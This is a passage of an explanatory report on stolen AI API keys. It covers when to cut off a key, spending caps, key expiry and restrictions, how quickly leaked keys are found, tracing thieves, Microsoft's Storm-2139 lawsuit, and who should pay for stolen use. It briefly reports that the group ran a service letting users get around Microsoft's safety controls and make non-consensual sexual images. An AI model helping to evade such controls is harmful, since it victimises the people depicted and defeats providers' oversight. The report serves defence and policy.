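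The owner has to search the log of administrative changes for every account, key and permission added after the break-in. This can take days, and at $2,000 a minute the owner can't afford to wait. It is safer for the provider to block all AI calls from the account first, then restore them one program at a time as the owner confirms each. A company that uses one key for everything will lose all its AI programs until the check is finished. If each program has its own key, the company can restore the essential ones first.

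### Cutting off an innocent customer

Automatic cut-off is attractive because it removes the wait for a person, but most alerts may be false. Suppose a provider can either cut off a key as soon as an alert arrives or wait 30 minutes for the owner to reply. Cutting it off at once is worthwhile if:

**share of alerts that are right × loss avoided > share that are wrong × cost of a needless outage**

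In the earlier example of a million keys, a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate raised about 105 false alarms for each real theft it caught. Cutting off a key immediately avoids $60,000 when a thief is spending $2,000 a minute, so automatic cut-off would save money only if the average needless outage cost less than about $570. When a thief is spending $5,000 a day, cutting off the key immediately avoids about $104, and the average needless outage would have to cost less than a dollar. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, these limits would rise to about $57,000 and $99.

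Even when an alert is correct, cutting off a shared key stops the owner's work as well as the thief's. How much harm this does depends on the customer. A company that uses a model to draft newsletters would barely notice half an hour without it, but a hospital that uses one to sort urgent messages could miss a patient who needs help.

Providers can take milder steps, such as blocking only requests from the unfamiliar address or only calls to a service that somebody switched on an hour ago. They can also slow the account down. Limiting the invented company to ten times its average spending would allow $20,000 a day, or about $14 a minute, but it would cut a $2,000-a-minute theft by more than 99 percent. The company would have to share that limit with the thief until somebody revoked the key, but that is better than having no service.

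The provider can't know whether a customer runs a hospital's message system or writes a newsletter, so the owner should choose the response to an alert for each key in advance. A sensible default for a new account would be a low cap that the owner can raise, because a customer who has never thought about theft is unlikely to set one.

### Keys that are worth less to a thief

A credential that expires quickly limits how long a thief can use it. If a credential lasts one hour and the thief copies it at a random moment, it will work for another 30 minutes on average. At $2,000 a minute, the thief could still run up $60,000 in charges, so a cap is needed as well. Expiry also does little against someone who has stolen the login or long-term key used to issue the temporary credentials.

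Expiry is most useful when a leaked key isn't misused until much later. The AWS keys that an intruder used in late 2025 had probably leaked in 2022, and they would not have worked if they had expired after 90 days. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a case described below, says the company advises customers to use individual logins with defined roles for important systems, or to replace API keys regularly and keep track of who has them.

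Owners can also restrict what a key can do. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* (2026) reports experts' advice to limit each key to the services it needs. But according to The Hacker News, Truffle Security found that new Google Cloud keys were "Unrestricted" by default, so owners have to set the limit themselves.

A source restriction makes a key work only from certain addresses, such as that of the company's own server. Someone who copies the key to another machine can't use it there. This is probably the strongest protection for a program that runs in one place, but it is impractical for a phone app that connects from anywhere, and it fails if the intruder sends requests through the company's server.

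### Keys left in public code

Thieves find exposed keys quickly. Entro Labs, a security research group, deliberately posted working AWS keys on public sites such as GitHub and Pastebin. GBHackers' *LLMjacking* (2025) reports that strangers began probing the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case. The test did not measure the time to the first large bill, but Unit 42's cases of resale within minutes of exposure suggest that a large bill can follow soon after.

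Automatic scanners look for such keys in public code and report them to the company that issued them, which can block the key or warn the owner. A block within five minutes would have come before even the earliest probe in Entro's test, while a block after an hour would have come 43 minutes after the average first probe. A thief who started spending immediately at the rate in Google's case would run up $86,000 in those 43 minutes, so a warning email that the owner reads the next day is too slow.

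There is little public evidence on how fast providers act. Google told The Hacker News that it blocks leaked keys that try to use Gemini, but gave no response time. Microsoft's lawyer Steven Masada writes that the company revoked the thieves' access "upon discovery" in its own case (Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*). That phrase doesn't indicate how long the thieves had already been using the keys.

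Blocking every exposed key would also do harm, because some are public on purpose. The Hacker News reports that the security company Quokka scanned 250,000 Android apps and found over 35,000 different Google keys. Many of these presumably serve maps and similar features, and cancelling them all would break the apps. Google avoids this by refusing only these keys' calls to Gemini.

Scanning doesn't help with keys that never appear in public, such as those that malware copies from a programmer's computer.

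### From a log entry to a person

After a theft, investigators can use a complete key log to find which credential the thief used, when, from which addresses, for which models and how much it cost. This is usually enough to separate the stolen use from the owner's and estimate the bill. They may also be able to tell when the theft began, if the provider or the owner kept the log for long enough. The prompts can add a lot of information, but Microsoft keeps them for at most 30 days, and not at all for approved customers who have switched off abuse monitoring.

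An IP address identifies a server rather than a person, so the investigator has to ask the hosting company who rented it. If that customer is a reseller, the investigator also needs the reseller's records, which are available only if the reseller kept them and someone can seize them.

To reach the final user, an investigator may need to get the hosting company's records, identify the reseller from them and obtain the reseller's records. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of reaching the user is 12.5 percent even with a perfect log from the provider, because better logging would not change any of these steps.

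Investigators sometimes make more progress by examining the reseller's business. Cohen and Fogel traced the shop they studied to someone using the name "Hecker", which appeared on the site's administration page. The site also had technical details in common with another service. This gave them an alias but not a legal identity.

### Microsoft and Storm-2139

The best-documented attempt to trace the users of stolen AI keys is Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited images with its Azure OpenAI service. It then found that the keys were stolen. The affected customers included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

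So Microsoft discovered the theft because of the content the group made. If the group had made only harmless pictures, Microsoft might not have noticed, or might have left the customers to find out from their bills.

According to the complaint, the group ran a service that let others create images with the stolen keys and get around Microsoft's safety controls. Its users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft has said publicly that customers had exposed the keys and the group had collected them from public sources, but the complaint says it is unknown exactly how the group obtained all of them.

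Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024 (Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024)). CyberScoop reports that Microsoft then knew them only by the websites and tools they used. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Masada expected the seizure to yield evidence about who was involved and how they made money.

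The lawsuit produced some of the leads. After the court made the filings public in January 2025, members of the group guessed at each other's identities online, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed those lawyers to blame others, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). One email described a resale server with more than 3,500 users. If that unverified figure is right, thousands of people could have shared a single address in a victim's log.

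On 27 February 2025, seven months after the discovery, Microsoft named four people in a civil case as the alleged main developers: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason, though it can bring them again. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and elsewhere.

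All four allegedly built or ran the service. The complaint also lists seven of the service's users, but it identifies four only by online alias and three only by the country where they seem to live. Microsoft had court orders, a seized website and informers, but it had not publicly named anyone who typed the prompts.

The three users identified by country (Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark) apparently got into Microsoft's systems without making anything that broke its content rules. Microsoft found them because it was investigating a service that other people had used for harmful purposes.

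It is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled or police have arrested anyone. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases that runs to June 2026, says the action cut off the group's income but mentions no arrest or judgment. The list does mention arrests or prison sentences for two other cases.

Microsoft called the lawsuit a powerful deterrent. It may well have deterred this group, but Google saw an organised resale trade by late 2026, so any wider effect was limited. Few victims could do the same. Microsoft's staff and outside lawyers spent months on the investigation, and a three-person company could not pay for that work even if it eventually recovered its money.

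### Who pays for stolen use

Providers generally bill the customer for stolen use, as Infor.pl explains, but the contract terms are less clear about who must pay. The Microsoft customer agreement quoted in the complaint requires customers to control who uses the service and makes them responsible for use that breaks the agreement. That clause concerns violations rather than charges, and a customer could argue that a thief isn't one of its users. In the same complaint, Microsoft says the group took the value of the stolen services from Microsoft. It is unclear whether the customers also had to pay for those services.

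Providers may waive a bill as a favour, but it is also unclear how often they do. The team in Mexico reported that Google's support staff did not waive its charges. The headline of TechRadar's *Google API keys give attackers unauthorized Gemini AI access* quotes a claim that a $15,000 bill destroyed a solo developer's start-up. Many of the developers in that report had followed Google's earlier guidance on public keys and got no warning when the keys gained access to Gemini, so it is hard to justify charging them for carelessness.

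Current practice also gives providers only a weak reason to look for theft. If a provider spends 40 cents to serve each dollar of AI use, serving $1 million of stolen requests costs it $400,000. The provider gains $600,000 from the theft if the victim pays in full, and loses $400,000 if it cancels the bill. Providers don't necessarily want the money, since a victim may refuse to pay or move to a competitor, and the thief uses chips that other customers need. But a provider that had to cover the loss would have a much stronger reason to pay for live alerts and night staff.

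US federal law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, which gives the card company a reason to prevent fraud. A similar rule for AI keys would put the cost of unauthorised use on the provider, which sees every request, can compare accounts and chooses the default settings.

There are good objections to making providers pay for everything. Customers would have less reason to protect their keys, and only they can keep a key out of public code. Some would run up a large bill and then blame a thief, which is hard to disprove if the requests came through the customer's own server. Providers might also cut off accounts at the first odd sign to protect themselves, causing more outages for honest customers.

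Splitting the cost would meet most of these objections. For example, the owner could be liable for each day's stolen use up to ten times the account's average daily spending, and the provider for the rest. The team in Mexico, which normally spent about $6 a day, would have owed about $120 for two days instead of more than $82,000. The invented company would pay for the whole $5,000-a-day theft, because its limit would be $20,000 a day, so it would still have a reason to protect its key. The provider would bear most of the cost of the fastest thefts, which a live cap can stop within minutes.

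No provider is known to have tried such a rule for AI keys, so its effect on detection is a prediction. The outcome of a dispute would depend on whether a thief or the owner made the requests, so the provider would have to keep request-level logs, including source addresses, at least until the customer's deadline for contesting the bill.
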